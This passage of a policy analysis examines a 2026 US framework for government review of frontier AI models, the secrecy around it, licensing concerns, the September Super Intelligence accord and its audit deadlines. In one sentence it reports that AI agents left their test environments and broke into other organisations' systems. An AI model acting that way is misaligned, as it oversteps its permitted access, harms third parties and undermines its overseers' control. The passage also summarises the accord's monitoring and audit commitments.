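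The White House cited national security when it objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. But "risk" can refer to what a model can do or to what its users will probably do with it. GPT-5.5-Cyber's looser filters made it more dangerous if misused, but only vetted defenders could use it. An official who considered only a model's abilities would probably include both models in a review. One who considered the users might decide that the restricted release had already dealt with the risk and that neither model needed a review.

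Outsiders also cannot tell whether either model would have passed the NSA's classified threshold, or whether GPT-5.5-Cyber would have counted as a separate model from GPT-5.5. A developer planning a similar release would face the same questions and might get answers only by asking the government.

### Why the White House kept the framework private

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document would keep changing, according to Mitchell. A White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the June order did not require publication. But the order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold, and many observers had expected to see the rest.

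Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had criticised the 90-day window in May, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a precedent for classifying the tests while making the rules public. For decades, American export rules have stated publicly which products need a licence, using measures such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests similar public criteria for AI models, based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept secret.

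This answers the national security argument well, although computing power would be a crude predictor of hacking ability. The argument that the framework will change is weaker, because agencies regularly revise published rules.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the agencies could not claim executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had not indicated when it might publish the document. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 13 October, and there is no sign of a release since.

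### Did the review become licensing?

Adam Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. His article for the centre, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government had acquired the main powers of a licensing authority without a law. Officials could set the standard for a model, influence who got it early and decide when the public could have it. Conner argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, because the export controls on Anthropic in June showed every other developer what might follow a refusal.

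Conner also describes how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened. They are still reasonable objections to a process with no public criteria, because outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism.

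The framework's critics included the administration's political opponents and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. Thierer called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy.

The administration responds that the review is voluntary. This is legally correct, as it was when an official said the same about GPT-5.6 in July.

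Conner's argument is about what would happen to a developer that refused. De Mooy similarly argues that the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The events of June support both arguments but came before the framework. Since August, no developer is publicly known to have refused a review, and officials are not publicly known to have used the framework to delay a model. There is therefore strong evidence that the government controlled some releases in early summer, but much weaker evidence that the August procedure works as a licence. Publishing the terms would help the administration's case, since outsiders could then check whether a developer is free to leave.

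Conner wants the government to have power over dangerous models. He accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The government's power over developers would be more explicit than under the order, but developers could challenge it.

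### Which models went through the review

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case. In early September, Sam Altman told Axios that the company had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive". He did not describe the tests or mention any resulting changes. OpenAI released the model that month. The length of the review is not public.

Altman's praise is weak evidence of how well the review worked, because OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who ran it. It does show that at least one leading developer used the process for a major release and was willing to say so.

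Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so this access was part of the informal testing that preceded it. The June interventions over Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 also came before the framework, so a developer cannot use their length to estimate how long an ordinary review takes.

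There may have been others. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the government has examined, how many developers declined, or whether reviews usually take the full 30 days.

The role of allied governments is also uncertain. Altman said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. His remark suggests that American reviews have not ended cooperation with Britain's AISI, but it does not establish whether AISI may test a model during the American review period. Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments might be trusted partners, the European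 Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

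The federation would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experience, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. An assessor would test the model, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The government divides the work similarly when it approves cloud services for federal agencies.

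NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so that a power company or software maintainer could see whether it qualified. This would largely address Conner's concern about favouritism, because a rejected organisation could compare itself with the criteria.

The proposal for assessors is less complete. These centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but many rely on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to contradict the NSA. The federation acknowledges that another step would take time and money. Because at most 30 days are available, the assessors would have to work alongside the NSA instead of waiting for it to finish. Several agencies reportedly have a role in the review, which may also mean that the NSA director has less control than the federation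 assumed, but this is hard to tell without the text.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration's next agreement with the developers concerned their internal safety controls. It came after several companies disclosed over the summer that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose xAI was by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft had attended the August briefing but did not sign.

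Each company agreed to four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent it from breaking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
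- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

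Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Existing law might provide one, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned could conceivably face a case, but that would punish the false statement and would not force the company to improve a weak audit.

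The accord took its name from an order Trump signed the same day. The order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was using the name CAISSI by October, presumably because of the order.

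On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson is one of the vice chairs. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had set no dates. Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House statement for these deadlines.

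| What each company should have done | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Published a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Brought basic company standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Held a first compliance review by independent directors (a target) | 31 January 2027 |

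The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later with no completed audit to discuss. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so the first review may have little to examine beyond the company's own plans. The board commitment is also worded more softly than the others. The companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by that date, according to the statement quoted by CNA (2026).

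Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Companies do the same with financial auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards and can lose the right to practise. Under the accord, the companies develop their own standards together. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggested for the NSA's reviews would avoid the conflict of interest, but there might be too few of them to audit every developer.

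### Release decisions and the bills in Congress

The accord does not regulate whether or when a company may release a model. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length, and none of them gives the government early access or requires a developer to wait for an auditor's approval. A board committee could hold back a model after a bad report, but boards already had that power. A company could also choose to write release conditions into the minimum standards.

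The accord also mainly addresses a different danger from the one that started the debate in the spring. Its controls are meant to stop models from hacking in unintended ways, whereas Mythos Preview alarmed officials because it could follow a user's instructions to attack someone. The commitment to monitor cyber capabilities covers part of that risk, but decisions about who may use such a model stay with the developer and, if the developer takes part, the order's review.

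Congress could make either arrangement mandatory. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting on 29 September. But the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian control. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor from Massachusetts, told Fortune that this work belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, De Mooy writes, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. Conner cites the AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt to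 address restrictions on models. None is known to have become law by early December.
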